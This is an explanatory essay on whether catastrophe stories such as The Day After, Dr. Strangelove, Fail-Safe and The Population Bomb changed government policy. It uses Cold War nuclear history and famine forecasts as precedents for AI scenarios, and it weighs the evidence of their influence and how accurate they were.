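# Catastrophe stories and policy: The Day After, nuclear winter, Y2K and other precedents for AI scenarios

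## What would show that a catastrophe story changed policy?

A catastrophe narrative is a vivid account of a disaster that has not happened, told as fiction, popular science, forecast or news. Such narratives have reached large audiences since the late 1950s, and journalists, historians and film-makers have credited several with changing what governments did. The best-known claim is about *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. President Ronald Reagan had watched it at Camp David some weeks earlier. According to the popular account, the film turned him away from an arms build-up and towards the disarmament treaty he signed four years later.

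Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) claims in its title that *The Day After* changed Reagan's thinking, and Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, defends a strong form of that claim. In Brunet and Fryers (2023), *'Can anybody hear us?'*, Brunet, a historian, thinks it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War and counts it as one factor among many. The claim is hard to settle because we can't know what Reagan would have done without the film. He saw it in the same autumn that the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and a US barracks in Lebanon was bombed, and he seems to have disliked nuclear weapons well before then.

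People who worry about artificial intelligence now cite the film as a model. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin retold the Reagan story in March 2026 in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a podcast episode about a new documentary, and Raskin said that "we need a Day After for AI". Whether that is a sensible thing to want depends partly on what the earlier stories did. The main cases are:

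- **1959 to 1964:** *On the Beach*, *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, films about nuclear wars that no government meant to start.
- **1968:** *The Population Bomb*, a book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine.
- **March 1979:** *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power plant, in cinemas about two weeks before the real accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.
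- **June 1983:** *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly sets off a nuclear war.
- **October to December 1983:** the nuclear winter campaign, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that smoke from burning cities would severely cool the planet.
- **November 1983:** *The Day After*.
- **The 1990s to 1 January 2000:** Y2K, the alarm about computers that stored years as two digits.
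- **May 2004:** *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden climate shift that freezes much of the northern hemisphere.
- **The 2020s:** dramatized scenarios about AI.

These cases are not independent. Overpeck's (2012) history of how Americans received *The Day After*, *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, traces the idea for the film to Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive who had just seen *The China Syndrome*. Three of the entries fall within a seven-month span in 1983, so it is hard to credit any one of them with what governments did next.

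### Nuclear policy in the early 1980s

Deterrence means preventing attack by keeping the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in return. It works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, so each superpower kept building warheads and spread them across silos, submarines and bombers. By 1983 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union more than 30,000. Supporters of this arrangement, known as "mutual assured destruction", argued that no government would start a war it was certain to lose. Critics replied that a false alarm or a mishandled crisis could start one anyway.

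After taking office in 1981, Reagan raised military spending, and some of his appointees suggested that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Overpeck recalls that Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended sheltering in ditches under doors and dirt. Opponents rallied around the nuclear freeze, a movement to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons by both superpowers, without requiring either to disarm. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York against the arms race. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, reports 77 percent support for a mutual freeze, with little difference by age, sex, income or education. According to Overpeck, polls also found that about as many people doubted the Soviet Union would keep to such an agreement.

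In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, partly in space, that would destroy missiles in flight. At least in its aim, SDI broke with deterrence, because a country that can stop missiles has less need to threaten retaliation. In *Fallout*, a book of essays on American nuclear culture, the historian Boyer (1998) judges that SDI undercut the freeze campaign. That seems plausible, since SDI gave people who feared nuclear war a different remedy to support.

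The Soviet Union had deployed new missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO planned to answer with American Pershing II and Tomahawk missiles, which became known as the Euromissiles. A Pershing II launched from West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes, leaving very little time to check a warning. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* notes that the first ones arrived at about the time *The Day After* aired. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Admirers of the film usually have this treaty in mind when they credit it with changing policy.

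### Reach, salience, attitudes and policy effect

A film can be influential in at least four ways. It can be seen by many people (reach), make an issue more prominent in their minds (salience), or change what they think should be done about it (attitudes). It can also have a policy effect, meaning that a decision, law, budget or treaty would not have happened without the film, or would have happened at a different time or in a different form.

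About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, and Overpeck reports that 62 percent of the households watching television at that hour had it on. Nuclear war was also more on people's minds afterwards, though Fiske found that this faded after several weeks. But repeated studies found no measurable change in what people wanted done about nuclear weapons. This may be partly because there was little room for change. Craig, interviewed for GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), described a "nominal" shift in a public that already strongly favoured disarmament.

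The film could still have affected policy without changing public opinion, because stories can reach governments in other ways. Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983), in *Media and agenda setting*, built an experiment around a single media event and tracked the general public, interest-group leaders and policy makers. The event made the issue seem more important to the public and to policy makers. Policy changed afterwards, but the study suggests that this was because journalists and government staff had worked on the change together, not because of public opinion. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, contrast research on the public's agenda with research on policy makers' agenda, and regret that the two groups of researchers talk so little.

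A story with a tiny audience might matter a great deal if that audience includes people who make policy. Reagan saw *The Day After* before almost anyone else in the country, so his reaction did not depend on the 100 million people who later watched it. He had also watched *WarGames* at Camp David, and *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* (Trock, 2026) traces the first American cybersecurity laws to that screening. A story can also reach a huge audience and worry people for a few weeks without changing any decision, and this is probably more common.

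### Evidence for a policy effect

A story changed policy if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so the evidence has to come from the order of events, a document or witness that links the story to the decision, or a comparison with places, groups or times without the story.

The order of events is the easiest evidence to check. Reagan announced SDI more than six months before he saw *The Day After*, so the film cannot have prompted the announcement. The INF Treaty came after the film, which could therefore have influenced it, but four years separated them, and Gorbachev came to power in that time. In process tracing, a method for testing causal claims within a single case, this kind of check is called a hoop test. A hypothesis that fails is rejected, while one that passes gains only a little support. In *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the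 Social Sciences*, the political scientist Mahoney contrasts it with the smoking-gun test, which can confirm a hypothesis outright.

Some arguments that *The Day After* changed policy rest on evidence that barely tests the claim. *The Power of Movies, Then and Now* (Intondi 2024) offers as proof of the film's success "the fact that we are all alive right now". We would also be alive if deterrence had held and the film had made no difference.

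A memorandum in which an official orders a review because of a film would come close to a smoking gun. Failing to find one would weaken the case for the film's influence without ruling it out, according to the account of smoking-gun tests in BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods. Officials do not write down everything that affects their decisions. Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", which is good evidence of his mood but much weaker evidence that the film changed policy.

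Many witnesses also have a stake in the answer. Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, takes credit for the INF Treaty in *TWELVE WORDS THAT CHANGED MY LIFE*. He writes that Reagan signed the treaty on a trip to Iceland, but the 1986 Iceland summit ended without a treaty, and Reagan signed it in Washington the following year. Meyer could still be right about Reagan's state of mind, but these problems are a reason to look for a witness who was present.

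Comparisons give the best evidence where they are available. Researchers can compare viewers with non-viewers, or a country that showed a film with one that did not. They can also survey people before and after a broadcast, using either the same people both times (a panel) or fresh samples. But a film can also affect people who did not watch it. Fiske cites a study in which both viewers and non-viewers of *The Day After* reported more thoughts about nuclear war afterwards, apparently because the press coverage reached everybody. A survey that measured only the difference between the two groups would have missed this increase.

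A decision by one president has no control group. The nearest substitute is to compare the president with himself at an earlier time. The popular story about Reagan is weakest on this comparison, because Craig, who tells it with enthusiasm, also describes Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist whose staff kept the fact well hidden. A film that confirms a president's old conviction could still affect when he acts, even though it did not give him the conviction.

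The story and the policy may also have a common cause. Boyer counts three waves of American nuclear fear: after Hiroshima, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and in Reagan's first term. Each brought together films, journalism and activism. During the second, public alarm about fallout from weapons tests helped produce the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests. The film *On the Beach* and much of the political pressure for the treaty grew out of the same fear, so the film's appearance in those years does not by itself show that it led to the treaty.

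### What it means for a scenario to be accurate

Whether a story changed policy is a separate question from whether it was right, and the second question has several parts. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a possible scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. For catastrophe stories it helps to add timing, which gives four questions: whether the mechanism is real, how large the harm would be, how likely it is, and when it would come.

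Suppose a novelist writes about an old earth dam above a town of 40,000. In the novel, seeping water carries soil out of the dam until it collapses next spring and drowns the whole town. Engineers then inspect the real dam. The novelist is right about the mechanism, since seepage does destroy dams this way, but badly wrong about the death toll, the probability and the timing. The reservoir is small, so a breach would kill about 300 people. The engineers put the chance of a breach at 1 in 2,000 a year. The danger grows slowly as the dam ages and will be most serious in about thirty years. The town might still repair the dam because of the novel, and might be wise to, though a maintenance programme would serve it better than an evacuation.

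Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two makes a rare disaster and a frequent small accident look the same. The engineers' figures, for example, multiply to an expected 0.15 deaths a year, the same as for a road junction that kills one person every six or seven years. Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the same list of scenarios and consequences without the probabilities. By that definition, most disaster films portray a hazard rather than a risk, and only one scenario from it.

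The missing probability matters because audiences tend to supply one themselves. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works well enough for everyday events, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it can mislead when the example comes from a film. Absorption in a story may add to the effect, because a viewer who is following the characters spends less effort questioning the premises and can come away with changed beliefs despite knowing that the story was invented.

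*The Day After* was well suited to producing both effects. Fiske reports that when researchers asked Americans by telephone to describe a nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete detail, and focused more on ruined buildings than on people. The film showed a farming family busy with a daughter's wedding, and then showed what happened to them. The studies Fiske reviewed found essentially no change in how likely viewers thought nuclear war was, though one would expect the film to make it seem more likely. Overpeck mentions a poll in which people thought it less likely after watching.

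## Were the accidental nuclear war films of the 1960s right, and did officials listen?

*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, the two accidental-war films of 1964, got several details of American bomber control wrong, but they were more accurate than the US Air Force admitted about whether someone other than the president could start a nuclear war. Neither film can have caused the two best-known safety measures of the period, the locks on nuclear weapons in Europe and the Washington-Moscow hotline, because the Kennedy administration had adopted both before either film came out. The novels they were based on came earlier, so their influence is harder to rule out.

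### How war starts in each story

Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, an American general believes war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that the United States will lose unless it strikes first. He sends his bombers to attack without permission, expecting that Washington will then have to launch a full-scale attack. One bomber misses the recall order, and the president offers to let the Soviets destroy Atlantic City in return for the city they are about to lose. The bomber fails to destroy its target, and the two countries avoid a wider war.

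Stanley Kubrick turned the novel into a satire, *Dr. Strangelove*, and kept its mechanism. General Jack D. Ripper, who commands a bomber base, thinks that fluoridated water is a communist plot. He sends his airborne bombers the code for "Plan R", which lets a lower-ranking commander order retaliation if a Soviet attack has killed the leaders in Washington. The crews switch on a device that blocks every radio message without a three-letter prefix that only Ripper knows. He seals the base and later kills himself. A British officer works out the letters and most of the bombers turn back, but a Soviet missile has wrecked the radio on one of them. Its bomb sets off a "doomsday machine", which the Soviets had built to retaliate automatically but had not yet announced.

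In *Fail-Safe*, the 1962 novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an American squadron attacks Moscow by accident. Radar operators see an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and American bombers fly to their "fail-safe" points to wait for orders. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner off course. Then a condenser fails in a machine at headquarters, and a box in one squadron commander's cockpit displays a code that matches the secret codes the pilot and copilot carry, so the squadron heads for Moscow. The president cannot stop it, and he has New York bombed as well to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident. Sidney Lumet's film keeps this plot. George thought the plot was close enough to *Red Alert* to sue, and the two sides settled out of court.

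In reality the Air Force relied on a rule called positive control. A bomber that reached its waiting point had to turn for home unless it received an order to proceed, so a breakdown in communications would bring the aircraft back. *Time* magazine, which checked the novel against Air Force procedure, accused Burdick and Wheeler of a "complete reversal" of this principle. That seems too strong, because the crew in the novel attacks after receiving an order that looks genuine, and positive control offers no protection against a false order. *Time* was more convincing when it pointed out that the box and the faulty machine did not exist. Only the president could give the real order, people at several levels had to authenticate it, and pilots received it by voice.

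*Fail Safe* leaves out the people who would have checked the order to attack, and *Dr. Strangelove* leaves out the rule that only a president can give that order.

### Schelling's argument about accidents and decisions

One important reader of *Red Alert* was Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that the novel "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start". He did not think it described the real Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and supposed that George had invented the crucial details. But he was impressed by how plausible a story George could invent, and above all by the bargaining between the two governments at the end. The article appeared first in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and then in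 the magazine of the Air Force Association, so its readers included both people who feared the system and people who ran it.

Schelling's main claim was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Suppose a radar operator in one country sees what may be incoming missiles. If the country's forces can survive an attack, its leaders can wait for better evidence. If the forces can't survive, waiting may mean losing the ability to retaliate, so the leaders are under great pressure to fire. The other country's leaders know this, so they also have a reason to fire early. On this view, an accident is dangerous mainly when striking first brings a large advantage.

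This has consequences that neither side of the disarmament debate would have liked. A small, vulnerable arsenal might have fewer accidents but make accidental war more likely, because its owner would panic sooner. Keeping armed bombers constantly in the air might make leaders calmer, even if it caused more crashes. Nuclear-armed B-52s did crash, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive debris both times, but neither accident brought the superpowers near war.

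The record of false alarms also fits the argument fairly well. In October 1960 the new early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the system reported as a missile attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and waited. The equipment failed much as the novelists feared, and people decided not to act on the warnings. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few good decisions don't tell us much about how people would decide during a crisis.

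Schelling's remedy does less to address the danger in *Red Alert*. A survivable arsenal won't stop a general who has already launched an attack, because he isn't waiting for better evidence. The weapons have to be unusable without a code he doesn't have, or someone has to persuade the other government that the attack is unauthorised. Kennedy's administration took up both ideas within about three years of the article.

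### The official replies

*Fail Safe* ends with a disclaimer that, according to the Defense Department and the Air Force, "a rigidly enforced system of safeguards and controls" ensures that events like those in the film "cannot happen" (Murphy 2025, *Fail Safe (1964)*). *Dr. Strangelove* opens with a similar notice.

The Air Force also made its own film, *SAC Command Post*, which shows the underground headquarters in Nebraska, the telephone for relaying presidential orders and the steps crews took to authenticate them. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, uses a newspaper that an officer reads on screen to estimate that work began in about June 1963. Kubrick had described his "psychotic general" to *The New York Times* that April, and Burr thinks the timing was no coincidence. If he is right, the Air Force began responding to *Dr. Strangelove* before Kubrick had finished it.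 But Burr found no evidence that anyone ever showed *SAC Command Post*. He suggests that a film celebrating readiness for nuclear war had become awkward by 1964, when President Johnson wanted calmer relations with Moscow.

Burr also lists facts the Air Force left out, which undermine the claim that such events could not happen. Bomber crews had some physical ability to use their weapons without an order. President Eisenhower's administration had also started a programme to authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking the president. As Burr notes, this is the idea behind Plan R, and it was among the most closely guarded secrets of the Cold War. Kubrick and George exaggerated, since the real authority went to senior commanders and not to the head of one base. But they got the principle right, and their film was more accurate about it than the disclaimer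 was.

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, made a different complaint in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*, a 27-page booklet he expanded from a review of the novel. Burdick and Wheeler had called their story "true" in their introduction. They wrote that the accident might not happen as they described it, but that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur". The critic Robert Brustein thought it absurd to refute a shoddy fantasy at such length. Hook (1964) replied that he had attacked the book's claim to be sober truth.

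Burdick and Wheeler's claim rests on the unstated assumption that the chance of accidental war is the same every year. If it is, then however small that chance, the probability of at least one such war does approach certainty over time, but how quickly depends on the yearly chance. At 1 percent a year, the cumulative chance takes about 69 years to reach one half, and at 0.1 percent it takes almost 700. The yearly chance can also fall, for instance if weapons are fitted with locks, and if it falls fast enough the war may never happen. Hook was therefore right to reject the claim that accidental war was inescapable. Even if the chance stayed constant, "ultimately" could describe either a danger that needed immediate action or one that most readers could ignore.

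Hook also objected that the novel made the risks of defending freedom look larger than the danger facing "a free and peaceful world", and *Time* quoted him with approval. Readers would need an estimate of how likely accidental war was to judge that objection. Outsiders could hardly make one while the government kept secret who could launch the weapons.

### Did the stories lead to weapon locks or the hotline?

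The order of events excludes some of the possible claims:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | *Red Alert* (novel); earliest proposals for a hotline fail |
| December 1959 | *On the Beach* (film) |
| 1960 | Schelling's article; *Parade* magazine's hotline campaign |
| 6 June 1962 | Kennedy orders locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO |
| October 1962 | *Fail-Safe* (novel); Cuban missile crisis |
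| 12 December 1962 | United States formally proposes a hotline |
| 20 June 1963 | The two governments sign the hotline agreement |
| 30 August 1963 | The hotline begins operating |
| January 1964 | *Dr. Strangelove* (film) |
| October 1964 | *Fail Safe* (film) |

The lock order came before the novel *Fail-Safe* and both films, so of these stories only *Red Alert* could have influenced it, and the documents point to other causes. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962) includes an attached paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. He lists four things a lock might do: guard against "an individual psychotic", meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and keep a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. The first resembles the plot of *Red Alert*. But Wiesner mentions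 no novel, and he writes that existing measures had already dealt with that danger at least in part. Most of his paper concerns American weapons spread around Europe, many of them for use by allied forces.

The locks would probably have come without George's novel, because officials and their advisers had other reasons to worry about those weapons. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a research archive on presidential control, includes a study of accidental or unauthorised detonation that Fred Iklé and colleagues wrote at RAND in 1958, the year of *Red Alert*. Members of Congress toured the European storage sites in late 1960. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* includes a recollection that a US soldier in West Germany had instructions to shoot at the nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers if he feared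 that someone was about to misuse them. The State Department's *List of Documents* for the period records that Wiesner discussed the safety of nuclear weapons with the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter in February 1961.

The locks were simple. On aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, an electromechanical switch would keep the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. On some older bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner estimated that equipping all the weapons assigned to NATO would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. Kennedy chose that option over four narrower ones. In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

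NSAM 160 did not cover the bombers in *Dr. Strangelove* or *Fail Safe*, which belonged to SAC and flew from American bases, so it placed no new constraint on a commander in General Ripper's position. If officials had been responding mainly to the novel, they would probably have started with the weapons it was about.

The case that fiction influenced the hotline is stronger. George's novel *Red Alert* ends with two leaders trying to stop a war as it starts, and in 1960 Schelling drew the policy lesson that quickly explaining an accident to the other side might prevent a panicked reply. According to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, he later credited the novel with making governments more aware of the value of direct communication. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, used his magazine to campaign for a hotline, pressed the idea on both Kennedy and Richard Nixon during the 1960 election, and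 raised it in person with the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev during a visit to the United States.

Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, writes that people had suggested a hotline without success as early as 1958 and that the Cuban missile crisis suddenly made the idea appealing. Time reported that some messages between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours during the crisis. Within two months, the United States proposed a hotline, warning that "erroneous assessments" in a crisis could lead to a rapid and disproportionate response. This is close to Schelling's reasoning, though by then the officials had their own experience to draw on.

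Political scientists call a moment like this a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide. The crisis drew attention to the problem and created the political will. Schelling and Gorkin had helped to keep a solution available, and *Red Alert* had helped Schelling to think about it, so the novel may have contributed indirectly. The hotline would very likely have been set up at about the same time without the novel, but it is much less clear that this would have happened without the crisis.

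The president in *Fail Safe* speaks to the Soviet leader by telephone, but the real hotline used a teletype, which Kennedy preferred because he feared that a few heated words might lead to war. Leaders could still make threats in writing. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments exchanged twenty messages, and in one the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash and a "grave catastrophe" unless the fighting stopped within hours. President Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis then. In 1971 the two countries agreed to use the line to notify each other of accidental or unauthorised nuclear incidents, which was the use Schelling had in mind.

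### *On the Beach* and *The War Game*

Officials worried about two other films because they showed the consequences of nuclear war rather than how it might start. In *On the Beach*, Stanley Kramer's 1959 film of Nevil Shute's novel, fallout from a war in the northern hemisphere drifts south and kills the last survivors in Australia. The war's origin hardly matters to the plot, but one scientist guesses that somebody saw something on a radar screen and dared not wait, the kind of panicked decision Schelling described.

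The Defense Department refused to lend Kramer a nuclear submarine. Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the film shortly before its premiere, and the State Department and the US Information Agency prepared answers for officials to give about it. The head of civil defence, Leo Hoegh, objected that it would leave people feeling hopeless and less willing to prepare. The administration had a fair point that the film greatly exaggerated the death toll. Fallout does travel around the world, but its radioactivity falls quickly with time, and the arsenals of 1959 could not have killed everyone in Australia. Boyer names the film among the things that sharpened nuclear fear in those years, so the official answers do not seem to have calmed many people. The Reagan administration later tried something similar with *The Day After*.

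In 1965 Peter Watkins made a film for the BBC called *The War Game*, in the style of a documentary about a nuclear attack on Kent. Before deciding whether to broadcast it, the BBC showed it to senior civil servants and military officers. It then announced that it had decided independently not to broadcast the film because it was too horrifying for television. The BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had told the government privately that a broadcast might significantly affect public attitudes to the nuclear deterrent. His warning is good evidence that someone in authority expected the film to change opinions, but much weaker evidence that it would have. Britain kept its deterrent after the film reached cinemas and won an Academy Award. The BBC first broadcast the film in 1985.

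### *A House of Dynamite*

A similar dispute followed *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film about a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago. American interceptors fail to stop it, and an official in the film puts their chance of success at 61 percent. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported on an internal memo in which the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for the interceptors, disputed this figure. The agency wrote that the interceptors had been 100 percent accurate in testing for more than a decade.

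Both figures have some basis. By the date of the memo, the ground-based interceptors had hit their targets in 12 of 21 intercept tests since 1999, or 57 percent, slightly below the film's 61 percent. The last failure was in July 2013, and the agency's perfect record since then consisted of four tests, in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023. An interceptor that worked 61 percent of the time would pass four tests in a row about one time in seven, so the later results are encouraging but don't show that an interception is close to certain. The agency can reasonably say that early failures led to improvements and that the full record understates the current system's reliability. But its staff planned the tests in advance, and they would not know when to expect a real attack.

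The film's 61 percent figure is for a single interceptor, but commanders would normally fire more than one. If their failures were independent, two would stop the missile about 85 percent of the time, and four about 98 percent. A shared design fault, or a decoy that fooled all of them, would make the odds considerably worse.

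## Did The Population Bomb's famine forecasts lead to coercive policies?

*The Population Bomb* probably did not cause either of the large coercive programmes that critics connect with it, India's sterilisation drive of 1975 to 1977 and China's one-child policy. An Indian official had proposed compulsory sterilisation before the book came out, and the documented influences on China's policy were other people's work. But the book's author did call for coercion, based on a forecast that turned out badly wrong, and the book may also have made people in rich countries more willing to accept such measures.

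### Ehrlich's forecast and proposals

Paul Ehrlich, who studied butterflies at Stanford, gave a date for his catastrophe, unlike the accidental-war films of the 1960s. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opened with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Ehrlich was slightly less definite in later chapters, where he wrote that massive famines would come by the early 1980s at the latest if the pessimists were right, and that most of the evidence was on their side.

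Ehrlich argued that medicine and insecticides had cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates had stayed high. If 30 people per thousand are born each year and 10 die, the population grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years. The country must double its food supply in that time just to keep its people from being even worse fed. Ehrlich thought that poor countries had been falling behind since about 1958, and droughts in 1965 and 1966 seemed to confirm it. In 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Since growth had to stop eventually, he thought that either people would lower the birth rate or famine, disease and war would raise the death rate.

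Ehrlich then told three stories about the next fifteen years and called them "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, famine in China leads to a wider war in Southeast Asia and American nuclear strikes. China replies by setting off five bombs in the sea off the West Coast, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. The second ends in a general nuclear war, with fires and climatic changes that help make the northern two-thirds of the planet uninhabitable. (Ehrlich later took part in the nuclear winter campaign.) In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, the Pope approves abortion and contraception, and as many as half a billion people starve before the "major die-back" ends in about 1985.

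Some critics unfairly quote these plots as failed predictions. Ehrlich was sure that none of them would come true as written, but he added that they showed the kinds of disasters that would occur, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic story than the third. His disclaimer therefore applies to the details of the stories but not to the famines.

Ehrlich endorsed triage for food aid, an idea that the brothers William and Paul Paddock had taken from military medicine in their 1967 book *Famine 1975!* An army doctor with too many casualties treats only those whom prompt care can save. Under the same principle, the United States would send no food to countries that could manage alone, such as Libya, or to countries beyond hope, which the Paddocks thought probably included India. It would feed those in between, such as West Pakistan. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt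 some form of this policy.

In the United States, Ehrlich wanted a federal Department of Population and Environment, a right to abortion with a doctor's approval, and sex education in schools. He also proposed replacing the tax exemption for children with an addition to taxable income of $600 for each of the first two children and $1,200 for each later one. A couple earning $25,000 with ten children would then pay tax on $35,800. He discussed putting sterilising drugs in the water supply, but thought society would probably dissolve before any government did so. He still wanted the new department to fund research that might produce such drugs.

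Ehrlich's proposal for India was harsher. Sripati Chandrasekhar, an Indian official, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought Washington should have pressed the Indian government to do it and should have offered doctors, helicopters and surgical instruments. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he wrote. According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, he went further in a 1971 book, urging governments to use criminal sanctions against couples who had more than two children.

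Few people noticed *The Population Bomb* at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Then in early 1970 Johnny Carson invited Ehrlich onto *The Tonight Show*, which drew about 10 million viewers a night, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*. Ehrlich returned more than twenty times. The book had sold over 2 million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Television surely helped, but the publisher had been reprinting the book every month since September 1969, so demand was already rising before Carson's invitation.

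### The forecast against the record

Because Ehrlich gave numbers and dates, his forecast is much easier to check than a film's.

| Expectation in 1968 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in famines in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million people in that decade |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell from about 13 per thousand to about 10 by the late 1980s |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India had about 175 million more people by then, and its grain harvest had grown from about 95 to about 130 million tonnes |
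| World population doubles in 35 to 37 years | It took about 43 years |
| Family planning cannot control population growth | Births per woman fell from about five to a little over two |

*The Population Bomb* predicted far more famine deaths than occurred. Up to the 1960s, famines often killed more than 10 million people in a decade, and the figure is now one to two million, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Figures for a single decade are approximate, partly because researchers have to decide which years to assign deaths to. In *Deaths from famines by region and decade*, Herre, Samborska and colleagues (2017) spread each famine's deaths evenly over its duration, except for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, for which they had yearly numbers. These choices are too minor to explain the difference between a few million deaths and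 the hundreds of millions predicted.

Food supply per person also rose. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization puts the average in developing countries at 2,054 calories a day in the mid-1960s, 2,152 in the mid-1970s and 2,681 in the late 1990s. The gain during the decade in which Ehrlich predicted famine was only about 5 percent, and India's grain harvest grew only slightly faster than its population. The optimists were right by a smaller margin in those years than people now tend to assume, but food supply per person did not collapse.

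High-yield wheat and rice made much of the difference. Ehrlich reported that farmers had planted an estimated 16 million acres of new grain varieties in 1967–68, that these could at least double yields under good conditions, and that they were the most promising way to reduce the coming famines. But he advised planning on pessimistic estimates, because pests might destroy crops that nobody had tested for long. He quoted an expert who thought India's harvest of 93 to 95 million tons was about the most it could produce, and who gave two-to-one odds that harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The harvest reached about 108 million tons within three years. India's spring 1968 wheat crop, which farmers were bringing in as the book went to press, was more than 40 percent larger than the previous year's.

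Ehrlich was also partly wrong about the cause of famine, which he attributed to too many people and too little food. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* concludes that people often overemphasise food supply per person, and that better health and other long-term changes also made populations less vulnerable. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years around it. Floods had put labourers out of work and rice prices had soared, so the poor could not afford the available food, and a birth control programme would have done very little to help them.

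Some of what Ehrlich wrote had a basis in fact. World population was growing at about 2.1 percent a year in 1968, the fastest rate ever recorded, and has since doubled. India depended on American wheat in the mid-1960s. Ehrlich was also right that heavy pesticide spraying breeds resistant pests and that whalers had nearly wiped out the blue whale. Without the dates and death tolls, the book would have been a respectable work on environmental pressure, but it probably would not have sold millions of copies.

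### Ehrlich's later defence

In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, published the essay "The Population Bomb Revisited". They stood by most of the analysis, regretted that readers had taken the scenarios for predictions, and suggested that the book had been too optimistic about the future. They also argued that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Six years later, Ehrlich told an interviewer that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", according to Null's *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)* (2015).

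The figure of 200 to 300 million deaths does not vindicate Ehrlich's forecast, because it comes to about 5 to 7 million a year over four decades. In 1968 he had cited estimates of 3.5 million people starving each year worldwide and 5 million Indian children dying of malnutrition. He called the first number "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. His later figure thus describes roughly the same terrible chronic hunger that already existed when he wrote, in a much larger population, and not the increase he had forecast.

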